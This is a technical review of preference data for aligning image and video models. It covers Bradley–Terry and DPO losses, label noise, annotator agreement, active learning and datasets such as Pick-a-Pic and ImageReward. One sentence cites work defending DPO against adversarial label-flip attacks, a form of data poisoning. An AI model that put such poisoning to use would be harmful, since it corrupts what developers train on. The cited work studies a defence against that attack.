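# Data Quality in Multimodal Preference Alignment: Annotation, Active Learning and Preference Collection

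## Preference data for image and video models, and what makes it good or bad

Preference alignment is a late stage in training an AI model. Developers show people two outputs for the same request, record which one they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more outputs like it. The method was developed largely on text-only chatbots, but developers now also apply it to models that work with images and video. Preferences are harder to collect for these models because an annotator has to study a picture or watch a clip, compare it with a written answer or request, and often weigh very different kinds of faults. Researchers disagree about how much the quality of this data limits the models.

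Image and video models come in two families. Vision-language models, such as Qwen3-VL, take images or video together with text and answer in text. Image or video generators, such as HunyuanVideo-1.5, produce an image or a clip from a prompt. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu et al., 2026) lists recent models of both kinds, along with some, such as BAGEL and Show-o2, that do both jobs in one network.

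The basic record for both vision-language models and generators is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two outputs, and a label for the preferred one. For a vision-language model, the prompt might be a photograph of a bareheaded kayaker with the question "What is the kayaker wearing?" Answer A is "a yellow jacket", and answer B is "a yellow jacket and a red helmet". The annotator picks A because the helmet is a hallucination, meaning that the image does not support it. For a generator, the prompt might be "a red cup to the left of an open book". Image A looks like a professional photograph but has the cup on the right. Image B has the cup in the correct place, but its handle melts into the table. The annotator picks B. Anyone can check the photograph for a helmet, but there is no similar check for whether a misplaced cup is worse than a melted handle, so a second annotator could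 reasonably choose A.

The annotator may be a user, a hired worker, an expert or another AI model (an AI annotator).

### From choices to training

A choice says which output won and nothing about by how much. To get a graded signal out of many choices, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. It assumes that each output y for a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the scores:

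P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

A reward model is a network that learns such scores from preference pairs. Write w for the preferred output and l for the other. Training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

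reward-model loss = −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

The difference in the bracket is the margin. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.02 at a margin of 4, and 4.02 at a margin of −4, where the model ranks the pair the wrong way round. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that minimising this loss amounts to matching the model's predicted win probabilities to the win rates in the data. The loss does not depend on why an output won, so if seven annotators in ten pick the longer answer only because it is longer, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher.

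In the older procedure, developers then use reinforcement learning to tune the model towards high scores, with a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model (the reference). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. They started from a known result: the best solution to the penalised problem multiplies the reference model's probability of each output by exp(r/β) and rescales. Solving that equation for the score gives

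r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x

where π is the tuned model's probability and π₀ the reference's. The last term is the same for both outputs of a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the model itself:

DPO loss = −log σ( β log [π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)] − β log [π(l|x) / π₀(l|x)] )

The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred output, relative to the reference model, more than that of the rejected one. Pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly have the most influence on each update. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make a language model degenerate. However, the weighting also gives more influence to reversed labels, because when the model ranks such a pair correctly, the loss treats the ranking as a mistake.

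For a vision-language model, the formula is the same except that x also includes the image. Most of the methods surveyed in *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) use this loss or a variant of it.

Generators are more awkward. A vision-language model writes its answer piece by piece and computes a probability for each piece, so the probability of the whole answer comes almost free. Many image and video generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps. Countless paths lead from noise to the same finished picture, and adding up their probabilities is too expensive. Diffusion-DPO, the adaptation of DPO to these models, replaces probability with denoising error. It takes the preferred image, adds a random amount of noise, and has both the tuned model and the reference predict the noise. It does the same with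 the rejected image. If e is the tuned model's squared error and e₀ the reference's, then

Δ = [e(w) − e₀(w)] − [e(l) − e₀(l)]

Diffusion-DPO loss = −log σ(−β T ω Δ)

where T is the number of denoising steps and ω a weight for the noise level; *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the loss in this form. Lai and colleagues supply the reasoning behind the swap. The log-probability of a whole path is a sum over its steps, and each step's contribution, when the noise is Gaussian, comes down to a difference of squared errors. An inequality (Jensen's) then lets developers train on one randomly chosen step at a time, at the cost of minimising an upper bound on the loss they care about. It also follows from the formula that Δ can fall in two ways: the model may get better at denoising what people liked, or worse at denoising what they rejected.

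### Five meanings of quality

"Quality" in preference data can refer to at least five properties, and a dataset may do well on one while failing another.

The quality of preference data depends partly on whether its labels are correct. A label is wrong when it reverses the true preference, and the flip rate is the share of labels that do so. Some labels are wrong because annotators rushed, and others because of how the form was designed. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that alignment research has focused on algorithms and underestimated data. In an earlier version of the paper, *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024), they closely read part of Anthropic-HH, a text-only set of human choices between chatbot answers, and traced unreliable labels to six sources. One was the lack of a "both are bad" option, which left annotators to choose at random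 between two harmful or two false answers.

Flip rates are hard to measure because there is no list of true preferences to check labels against. In *Learning What Matters*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) pooled seven public vision-language preference sets, about 414,200 pairs in all, and had three AI models judge every pair. They kept the 77.6% of pairs on which all three models agreed with the recorded label. The other 22.4% includes pairs on which the models disagreed with each other, and presumably some on which all three rejected a correct label, so it is not a flip rate.

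Agreement between annotators is easier to measure than correctness, and people often report it as if it were the same thing. *TaP* (2025), a text-only study, reports that people agreed with each other on nearly 80% of pairs and AI annotators with each other on more than 90%. The AI annotators may have agreed more because they judged more carefully or because they make the same mistakes, and an agreement rate cannot distinguish the two. Low agreement is just as ambiguous. A 60–40 split over the cup and the book may accurately reflect differing tastes, in which case the Bradley–Terry model can use it as it stands.

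Raw agreement has a further defect, which is that some of it arises by luck. Cohen's kappa, the standard correction for two annotators, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what the two would reach if each kept to their own overall label frequencies but assigned the labels blindly. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than luck. Suppose two annotators label 100 items and agree on 80. If each uses the labels A and B equally often, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. If each says A 90% of the time, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is −0.02 / 0.18, or about −0.11.

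| Labels | Both say A | Both say B | They differ | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each annotator says A 50% of the time | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Each annotator says A 90% of the time | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0.82 | −0.11 |

The number is negative in the lopsided case because every time one annotator said B, the other said A. Their 80% agreement is therefore no evidence that they share an understanding of what B means.

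Lopsided labels are common when people judge outputs one at a time. In Flickr8k-CF, an older set of judgements on whether captions fit photographs, 88% of captions have the lowest score (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*). Two annotators who each gave that score to a random 88% of captions would agree on more than three quarters of them. Fleiss' kappa extends the correction for chance agreement to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha, defined as 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement, also handles missing labels and can treat a disagreement between 1 and 5 on a rating scale as worse than one between 4 and 5.

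Coverage is the range of tasks that the pairs represent. Chen and colleagues tagged each pair they kept with the three skills it most required. Locating objects made up 16.7% of the tags and describing a single object 15.1%, while geometry made up 0.4% and reasoning about code and sequences 0.1%. They tagged only pairs that passed the filter, so the original pool may have held more of the hard material, on which AI judges are more likely to disagree. Even so, a model tuned on this mixture would get very little guidance about geometry, however accurate the labels.

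Comparisons also differ in how informative they are. The reward-model loss changes a margin in proportion to 1 − σ(margin), which is 0.5 for a pair the model cannot order and 0.02 for one it already orders by a margin of 4. A competent reward model therefore learns almost nothing from a sharp photograph paired with noise, while the label for two almost identical photographs is likely to be close to random. Easy items also inflate evaluation results. Zhang and colleagues found that captions with the lowest human score, most of them obvious mismatches, make up a quarter or more of every test set they examined. Modern scoring models identify nearly all of these, which accounts for most of their reported correlation with human judgement. On the remaining captions, the recent test sets could not distinguish between three well-known scoring models.

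Finally, preference pairs differ in how closely their outputs resemble those of the model that developers want to tune. Data produced by the current version of that model are called on-policy. The derivation of DPO assumes pairs drawn from the reference model, but developers often reuse public sets in which other models wrote the answers. Rafailov and colleagues suggest narrowing the gap by first training the reference model on the preferred outputs. Lai and colleagues similarly say that reward models score more reliably when their training pairs come from models close to the one in use. Yu and colleagues warn that answers written with the help of people or GPT-4 can differ so much from a vision-language model's own that the tuned model overlooks details of the image. Letting the model write and judge its own pairs avoids this mismatch, but they rate the resulting data as still fairly poor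 because the judge is no better than the model.

### The bottleneck claim

In a March 2025 survey, Yu and colleagues named quality and coverage as the two data problems in aligning vision-language models. They argued that good data were scarce because multimodal material is harder to acquire and annotate than text, and that existing datasets covered too little mathematics, chart reading and reading of text in images. To the best of their knowledge, no public, fully human-annotated multimodal dataset exceeded 200,000 samples. The survey shares several authors with MM-RLHF, the largest human-labelled dataset in the survey's table, so they knew the cost of annotation first-hand but also had a stake in the claim that such data were scarce.

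Taken literally, the statement about size was wrong when they made it. *UrbanAlign* (2026) lists two far larger public sets of human choices between generated images, both from 2023: Pick-a-Pic, with more than 500,000 pairs, and HPD v2, with 798,000. But the survey is about models that answer in text, and for those the figure depends on what one counts. The table gives the main human-labelled sets, with figures from the survey, *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024), *InterMT* (2025), and *LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings* (Hirano, Wada and colleagues, 2025).

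| Dataset | What people supplied | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | Corrections of hallucinated answers | 1,400 | Yu and colleagues |
| LLaVA-RLHF | Choices between two answers | 10,000 | Yu and colleagues |
| VisionArena-Battle | Users' votes between two anonymous models | 30,000 | Chou and colleagues |
| InterMT | Scores and comparisons in multi-turn exchanges with images | 32,459 | *InterMT* |
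| MM-RLHF | Annotations of answers about images, video and safety | 120,000 | Yu and colleagues |
| Spica | Ratings of single image captions | 333,397 | Hirano and colleagues |

A dataset's advertised size can overstate how much preference data it contains. VisionArena advertises 230,000 conversations, but 200,000 of them have no preference vote. Spica, published in December 2025, has more than 200,000 ratings from 2,360 annotators. However, the audit by Zhang and colleagues shows that the 309,386 ratings in its training set cover only 106,532 distinct combinations of image and caption, and the rest of the dataset can add at most about 15,000 more. Much of the data is also not new, as the training set contains 68.4% of the ratings in the test set of Polaris, an earlier collection. Moreover, rating one caption is different from choosing between two answers. Researchers can turn ratings into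 pairs when the same image has several captions, and *NOBODY Was There* (2026) counts Polaris among its human preference sets, but Spica's training images have fewer than two captions each on average.

At least one of these datasets exceeds the survey's upper limit if we count human judgements about text that describes an image. None reaches that limit if we count only human choices between two answers, and MM-RLHF is still the largest dataset of that kind.

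A dataset's small size does not by itself show that data is the bottleneck, however. Experiments would support that claim if they kept the model and training method fixed, cleaned up the labels or added the missing tasks, and found that the tuned model improved more than it would have with a better algorithm. The claim would be weaker if these changes made little difference, or if developers could do as well without new human labels on images and video.

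Two results from 2026 bear on the last possibility. In *MSRL*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) call the scarcity of human-annotated multimodal preferences a fundamental barrier, but dispute that more multimodal data is the only way past it. They trained a reward model first on text-only preferences, then on pairs with captions in place of the images, and finally on a limited amount of true multimodal data. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two answers about an image, rose from 66.6% to 75.9% with no additional multimodal labels. This is good evidence that a large volume of image preferences isn't necessary. It is weaker evidence about quality, because the method still used hundreds of thousands of labelled text preferences, and the benchmark measures the reward model's accuracy rather than the behaviour of a model tuned with it.

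Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained a reward model without human preference labels. They fitted a small scoring layer to a frozen Qwen3-VL so that it ranked a caption from the web above a deliberately altered copy, and used labelled data only to choose which internal layer to read. They then retrained the scorer on outputs of the model they wanted to improve, with labels from an automatic checker. Hallucination in captions fell by 5.1 points on CHAIR, which measures objects that a caption mentions but the image lacks, and the pass rate for generated images rose by 5.4 points, even though the retrained scorer did worse on every reward-model benchmark. This is strong evidence that human labels are dispensable, at least for faults that a machine can check. The choice of data still matters. Two scorers trained on separate halves of the same data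 tied on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations, which Li and colleagues attribute to the different comparisons in each half.

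## What theory predicts about wrong labels and uninformative comparisons

A developer who suspects that a fifth of the labels in a preference set are wrong can estimate the harm in advance if the errors are random. More data can compensate for random errors, but not for errors that annotators share.

### Random flips

Suppose that people prefer A to B with probability p, and that a random mistake reverses any label with probability e, the flip rate. A recorded A is either a true A that survived or a true B that flipped, so the expected share of A labels is

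(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Suppose a response would win p = 0.9 of comparisons if every label were correct, but a random e = 0.2 of labels are flipped. Its share of recorded wins is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward margin between two responses equals the log-odds of winning, log[p / (1 − p)], so the flips reduce the margin from 2.20 to 1.05. A reward model trained on these labels would learn less than half of the true margin.

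Flipping labels at a rate e below 0.5 never turns a majority into a minority, so each pair keeps its order if there are enough labels. However, flips shrink large margins more than small ones. At e = 0.2, a 60–40 preference loses 40% of its log-odds, a 90–10 preference loses 52%, and a unanimous preference appears as 80–20. The log-odds also no longer add across pairs. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time. With flips at the same rate, these three figures become 74%, 74% and 79%, but Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the first two would predict 89% for the third.

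The number of labels needed to detect a preference depends on how far the recorded share lies from 50%. That distance is (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5), where p is the true share and e is the flip rate. Chance variation in a share shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so halving the distance quadruples the labels needed to distinguish a preference from chance. Flips therefore multiply the number of labels needed by roughly 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 2.8 at a flip rate of 0.2, 6.25 at 0.3 and 25 at 0.4. Placing a 60–40 preference two standard errors from a tie takes about 100 labels if none are flipped and about 280 if a fifth are.

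*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves a similar result for a corrected form of DPO. The number of pairs that guarantees a given quality again grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². The proof assumes that flips are random, that the developer knows the flip rate, that the model's log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features (up to normalisation), and that the starting model's outputs cover those features well. Large image and video models meet these conditions only loosely, so the factor is a rough guide to how fast the required number of pairs rises with the flip rate, but it can't predict the number a particular dataset will need.

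### Voting and corrected losses

One remedy is to ask several people about the same pair and keep the majority label. If each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of three is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. The table shows the same calculation for more votes and applies the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule to the remaining flip rate.

| Votes per pair | Majority is right | Pairs needed, relative to clean labels | Votes needed, relative to clean labels |
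|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 78% | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 84% | 2.2 | 11.0 |
| 9 | 90% | 1.6 | 14.0 |

By this measure voting wastes labels, because a majority label does not record whether the vote was 5–4 or 9–0. A developer with plenty of unlabelled pairs would do better to label more of them once each. Voting makes more sense when the outputs are expensive to produce, as with long video clips, or when the developer needs a trustworthy test set.

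The arithmetic also assumes that, once we know the right answer, one annotator's label gives no information about another's. *WOMAC* (2025) makes the same assumption about experts in prediction competitions. The assumption fails when annotators all overlook the same detail.

The other remedy leaves the labels alone and changes the loss. Write L(w, l) for the DPO loss on a pair as recorded, and L(l, w) for the loss with the label reversed. Label smoothing, also called conservative DPO, mixes the two:

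smoothed loss = (1 − e) L(w, l) + e L(l, w)

For a single label, this loss is lowest at a margin of log[(1 − e)/e], or 1.39 when e = 0.2, so one wrong label can't push the margin up without limit. But smoothing doesn't undo the effect of flipped labels. In the example above, where 74% of the labels favour A, the smoothed loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 64%, which is even further from the true 90%.

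Robust DPO, the method that Chowdhury and colleagues propose, subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

robust loss = [(1 − e) L(w, l) − e L(l, w)] / (1 − 2e)

Let a be the ordinary loss on the correct label and b the loss on its reverse. A correct label contributes [(1 − e)a − eb] / (1 − 2e), and a flipped one contributes [(1 − e)b − ea] / (1 − 2e). If we weight these by their probabilities, 1 − e and e, the b terms cancel and the sum is exactly a. The average loss is therefore the same as with clean labels, and 74% becomes 90% again. However, the training signal is more erratic, because robust DPO pushes the model in the wrong direction harder than plain DPO does on a flipped pair.

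Chowdhury and colleagues tested this on text by flipping 40% of the labels in a task where a small language model wrote positive film reviews. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 with plain DPO, 0.83 with smoothing and 0.99 with robust DPO, which matched training on clean labels. These flips were exactly the kind that the method assumes. Results were less favourable in *CompassDPO* (2026), another text-only study, which randomly flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset. Smoothing and robust DPO slowed the decline in performance, but it still dropped noticeably at the higher rates. *CompassDPO* attributes this to wrong labels distorting individual batches, which a global correction does not prevent. The paper also proposes a rival method, so the researchers had a reason to look for such weaknesses.

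Real label flips are unlikely to be random. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, argue that the chance of a mistake depends on what the annotator is judging. They estimate a separate flip rate for each pair from the length of the two texts, how predictable they are, and the current margin. Their loss ignores a pair if its estimated rate is 0.5 and reverses the label if the rate is higher. Their guarantee requires an accurate flip model, but they fit that model to the same unreliable labels, alongside the model they are tuning. Adaptive-DPO, covered in a later section, also adjusts the loss pair by pair, for image generators. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers an adversary who chooses which labels to reverse. Its defence discards or down-weights suspect pairs, but its guarantees still include a term for the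 remaining adversarial bias, even in a simplified linear setting.

Neither voting nor a corrected loss removes an error that most annotators share, because both treat the minority's labels as noise. Suppose annotators are right 70% of the time on average, with 77.5% accuracy on four fifths of the pairs and 40% on the rest, where the worse image has more vivid colours. A majority vote of nine annotators raises accuracy to 97% on the ordinary pairs but lowers it to 27% on the vivid ones. Overall accuracy improves to 83%, but the vivid pairs now account for 85% of the errors, up from 40%. Robust DPO with e = 0.3 also makes the vivid pairs worse, lowering the better image's share of preferences from 40% to (0.4 − 0.3)/0.4 = 25%.

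A reward model learns a bias that all annotators share just as it learns a preference for longer answers, and the bias can't be detected from the labels. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that if every annotator adds a bonus b(y) for some irrelevant property of an output, the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices perfectly with the score r(x, y) + b(y). More labels only make the estimate of that wrong score more precise. The same reasoning applies to AI annotators that share a systematic error, a case covered in a later section.

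To identify correct answers that most people miss, McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, ask each respondent for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Someone who spots a hidden fault may expect most people to miss it, whereas those who miss it have no reason to expect disagreement. The model can therefore favour an answer that only a minority gave. It performed well in seven studies of factual expertise, but questions of taste have no right answer to recover.

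### What makes a comparison informative

Even a correct label may add very little, as when a sharp photograph is paired with noise. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give a formula for reward models that score an output by a weighted sum of its features, as the last layer of a neural reward model often does. Let z be the difference between the two outputs' features and p the probability that people prefer the first. One label then adds

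p(1 − p) z zᵀ

to the Fisher information, a matrix whose inverse approximates the remaining uncertainty about the weights.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even split, 0.09 at 90–10 and 0.01 at 99–1, so it takes about 25 labels on a 99–1 pair to match one on an even pair with the same z. An even split isn't enough, though, because z is close to zero for two almost identical photographs and the label provides almost no information. The most informative pairs differ a great deal but appeal about equally. In the cup and book example from the previous section, choosing between a correct layout and a clean rendering shows how much the annotator values each.

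Statisticians have long used this matrix to decide what to measure. G-optimal design divides a labelling budget among the available pairs to minimize the largest variance of any predicted margin. For a pair with feature difference z, that variance is proportional to zᵀM⁻¹z, where M is the information collected so far. D-optimal design, which Shen and colleagues prefer, reduces the joint uncertainty about all the weights.

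Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that these designs reduce uncertainty even where it doesn't matter. Suppose a model estimates one pair's margin as 3, give or take 1, and another's as 0.2, give or take 0.5. G-optimal design favours the first pair because its margin is less certain, although its winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule subtracts the size of each estimated margin from its uncertainty and picks the pair with the largest result. The results here are −2 and 0.3, so it picks the second pair.

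The greedy rule can save many labels because near-ties need far more labels than other pairs. Zhao and Jun consider d pairs with unrelated features, where all but one have a margin of 1 and the last has a small margin ε. Finding the sign of that last margin takes on the order of 1/ε² labels. A method based on G-optimal design labels all pairs almost equally often, so it needs about d/ε² labels, while the greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

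They also analyse a second algorithm for more general pools of pairs. The main term in its label count depends on the hardest pair, which is the one with the largest ratio of the variance of its predicted margin to the square of its true margin. They prove that no method that works reliably on every such problem can improve on this term by more than a constant factor, which grows with the largest margin in the pool.

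These results assume that the score is linear in known features, that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, that no pair is an exact tie, and that repeated questions about the same pair yield independent labels. Success means ordering every pair correctly, so misordering a trivial near-tie counts as much as preferring a harmful answer. Zhao and Jun tested their methods on text and synthetic data, and left open how a better reward model affects the model tuned with it. In their synthetic test, always labelling the pair closest to a tie did much worse than the other methods, because it kept choosing small-margin pairs that all differed in the same way and left most of the feature space unexplored.

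### Informative pairs and reliable pairs

The case for near-ties counts reliable labels, and people are most likely to disagree when two outputs are close. Whether near-ties are still worth labelling depends on how the flip rate changes as they get closer. With flips, one label's information about the margin is

[(1 − 2e) p(1 − p)]² / [q(1 − q)], where q = e + (1 − 2e)p

| True preference | Flip rate | Information per label |
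|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 90–10 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 50–50 | 0.20 | 0.090 |
| 90–10 | 0.20 | 0.015 |
| 50–50 | 0.40 | 0.010 |
| 90–10 | 0.05 | 0.054 |

If the flip rate is the same for all pairs, near-ties remain the better choice, and their advantage grows from about threefold to sixfold. The order reverses if annotators are much less reliable on near-ties, so theory alone cannot settle which pairs to label. For example, with 40% flips on near-ties and 5% on clear pairs, a clear pair is worth about five times as much as a near-tie.

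Much published advice favours clear pairs. The review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes a rule that selects the pairs with the largest predicted margins, on the assumption that their labels are more reliable. FiFA, a filter for image-generator data (covered in a later section), also favours large margins. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving more weight to pairs where one answer is much worse, for instance because it is harmful, and less to pairs with minor differences. This advice partly addresses a different problem, which is how strongly to train on labels that already exist, and a developer may reasonably care more about avoiding serious faults than about ordering near-ties.

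Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical argument for pairs with a clear winner in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*. For each prompt, they sample several outputs, compute the probability that one output in each pair is preferred to the other, and take the variance of those probabilities. The mean is always 0.5, so the variance ranges from 0, when all outputs are equally good, to 0.25, when every comparison is one-sided. They bound the size of the DPO update for a prompt by a constant times the cube root of this variance, so a prompt with low variance should hardly change the model.

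Averaged over a prompt's pairs, the Fisher information from the previous section, p(1 − p), is exactly 0.25 minus the preference variance, so prompts that rank high on one measure rank low on the other. Fisher information measures how much a label reveals about an unknown score, while preference variance is meant to measure how far training can move a model once the preferences are known.

The bound can also fail at the start of DPO training, when the model being tuned is normally identical to the reference model. The bound uses the scores implied by the model being tuned, which are then all equal, so their variance is zero and the bound requires an update of zero. But the DPO loss produces a nonzero update whenever the preferred outputs differ systematically from the rejected ones. A second bound uses a separate reward model, which avoids this contradiction but adds error terms, including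 one for the disagreement between the reward model's scores and the implied scores. At the start of training, that disagreement is as large as the reward model's scores themselves.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem, although they too cover only text. Training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance gave a 37.0% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark, against a peak of 36.5% for the full dataset. Most of the data was therefore unnecessary for this benchmark. Large updates may not explain the result, though, because high-variance prompts also tend to have clearer winners and so more reliable labels. Guo and colleagues describe UltraFeedback's labels as human, but they came from GPT-4.

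### Ignorance and disagreement

Active-learning algorithms often select pairs for which the reward model predicts a preference probability close to 50%. The model may predict this because its training data contained few similar pairs, or because people are divided. Uncertainty from limited data is called epistemic, and uncertainty from variation in the outcome itself is called aleatoric. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives a coin toss as the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty. More labels reduce epistemic uncertainty, but once there are enough to establish that people split evenly, further labels on that pair are wasted.

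However, *JUCAL* (2026) notes that developers can sometimes reduce disagreement by measuring something extra. For example, if one group of people always prefers photographs and another always prefers drawings, a model that takes each person's group as an input can predict the choices of both.

A single label per pair cannot separate the model's ignorance from disagreement between people. For example, everyone might prefer A on half the pairs in one collection and B on the other half, while the model can't yet tell which pairs are which. In another collection, people might split evenly on every pair. With one label per pair, both collections yield half As and half Bs. With two labels from different people, the labels always match in the first collection but match only half the time in the second. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) formalises this idea.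 Its guarantees require several independent labels per item, though even a small number is useful. This is a reason to repeat some labels even where the earlier arithmetic favours new pairs.

Without repeated labels, developers often use a group of separately trained models to estimate both the inherent ambiguity of the data and the gaps in what the models have learned, but the two estimates overlap. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) tested this on photographs of faces that many people had each labeled with an emotion. Human disagreement had a correlation of 0.66 with the estimate of ambiguity and 0.59 with the estimate of learning gaps. An algorithm that used the second estimate to find what the model had not learned would therefore select many faces that people read differently.

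Even with repeated labels, an even split may mean that two outputs are equally good, or that one has a serious fault that people rarely notice, such as an object that vanishes for a moment in the background of a video. Xing models the log-odds of a choice as βΔ plus a bias term, where Δ is the difference that a careful annotator would see and β is the attention that people actually give. More labels would help estimate only the product βΔ, not its two factors. A product of 0.1 could come from a tiny difference under full attention (Δ = 0.1, β = 1) or a large one that people barely notice (Δ = 2, β = 0.05).

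Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C, and the majority is right about every pair. But the difference between B and C is easy to see, so the log-odds for that pair are five times those for the other two. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons raises B's score enough to rank B above A. Real distortions may be milder. In 15,001 votes between chatbots, Xing found no single set of scores that could explain the results, but the best set lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison.

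Xing suggests recording how long people take to choose. In an existing dataset of 31,854 judgements about the angle of a bar, average response time fell from 2.2 seconds on ties to 1.4 seconds at the largest difference, so it gave information about the size of the difference that a single choice did not. But the experiment varied only the size of the difference, not how well it was hidden. An annotator who never notices a fault may respond just as they would to a real tie.

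## What image datasets show about users and hired annotators

A flip rate is meaningful only once someone decides whose preference counts as true. Some image datasets record the preferences of people making images for themselves, while others record those of annotators paid to judge images that someone else requested.

### Choices by people making their own images

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known open collection of users' choices. Kirstain and colleagues built a web app for generating images and recruited users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. A user writes a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the losing image with a new one, and repeats this until the user changes the prompt. In a pilot, Kirstain and colleagues also tried a choice between two images without ties and a choice among four. The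 version with ties did best on user engagement and agreement between raters.

By the time they wrote the paper, 6,394 users had made 968,965 choices on 66,798 prompts. They also released a second version of the dataset with more than a million examples, and developers still train on it. *FestDPO* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2026) used it to tune fast image generators.

The main advantage of collecting preferences from users is that they know what their prompts were supposed to mean. Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to judge pairs from the test set and scored how well their judgments matched the users' choices, giving one point for a match and half a point when only one of the two chose a tie. These outsiders scored only 68.0%, while random guessing scored 56.8%. PickScore, a reward model trained on the dataset, scored 70.5%, which Kirstain et al. call superhuman, though they point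 out that the outsiders didn't know what the user had in mind. The disagreements could reflect this missing context, a difference in taste or a careless choice by the user, and the score can't separate these causes.

Pick-a-Pic identifies users only by an anonymous ID, so their ages, countries and occupations are unknown. It also doesn't record why they preferred an image. To limit careless judgments, Kirstain and colleagues required a Gmail or Discord login, banned people who judged implausibly fast or ran several copies of the app at once, and capped each user at 1,000 interactions, a limit they raised from time to time. They still warn that some users may have chosen carelessly.

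The app's design makes careless choices harder to spot. If the winning image keeps its place on the screen, a user who always clicks on the left will keep choosing the same image while new ones appear on the right. The data will then show that image beating a dozen others in a row, as it would if the user really preferred it.

The same design produces many pairs for a single prompt. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) found in *Human Preference Score v2* that 34.9% of the records in Pick-a-Pic came from the 4.7% of distinct prompts that occur more than 50 times. Kirstain and colleagues compensated when they trained PickScore by weighting each pair in inverse proportion to its prompt's frequency. Without this weighting, a small number of prompts has a disproportionate influence on the tuned model.

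Midjourney, a commercial image generator, is another source of users' choices. It returns four images for each prompt, and the user's selection is visible on the chat platform Discord. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) collected 331,955 Midjourney images and used 150,000 pairs based on these selections to train a reward model. *Human Preference Score* (2023) had already trained on users' picks from sets of two to four images. A choice among four gives three pairs with the same winner, but doesn't show how the other three images rank or what the user wanted the image for. Someone designing a book cover, for example, may pick the image with room for a title over a more beautiful one.

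### Judgements by hired annotators

Paying annotators lets a dataset's builders control who judges the images and by what rules. For *ImageReward*, an early example, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) took real users' prompts from a public database and recruited annotators through a data-labelling company. The annotators rated each image for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked the four to nine images for each prompt. Inspectors checked every annotation and sent invalid ones back. The work took two months and produced 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts.

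Despite the training and inspection, two annotators agreed on only 65.3% of pairs, and the researchers agreed with one another on 71.2%. Xu and colleagues chose their test prompts from those labeled by the annotators who agreed more with the researchers. A reward model that scores well on this test has therefore partly learned the researchers' preferences.

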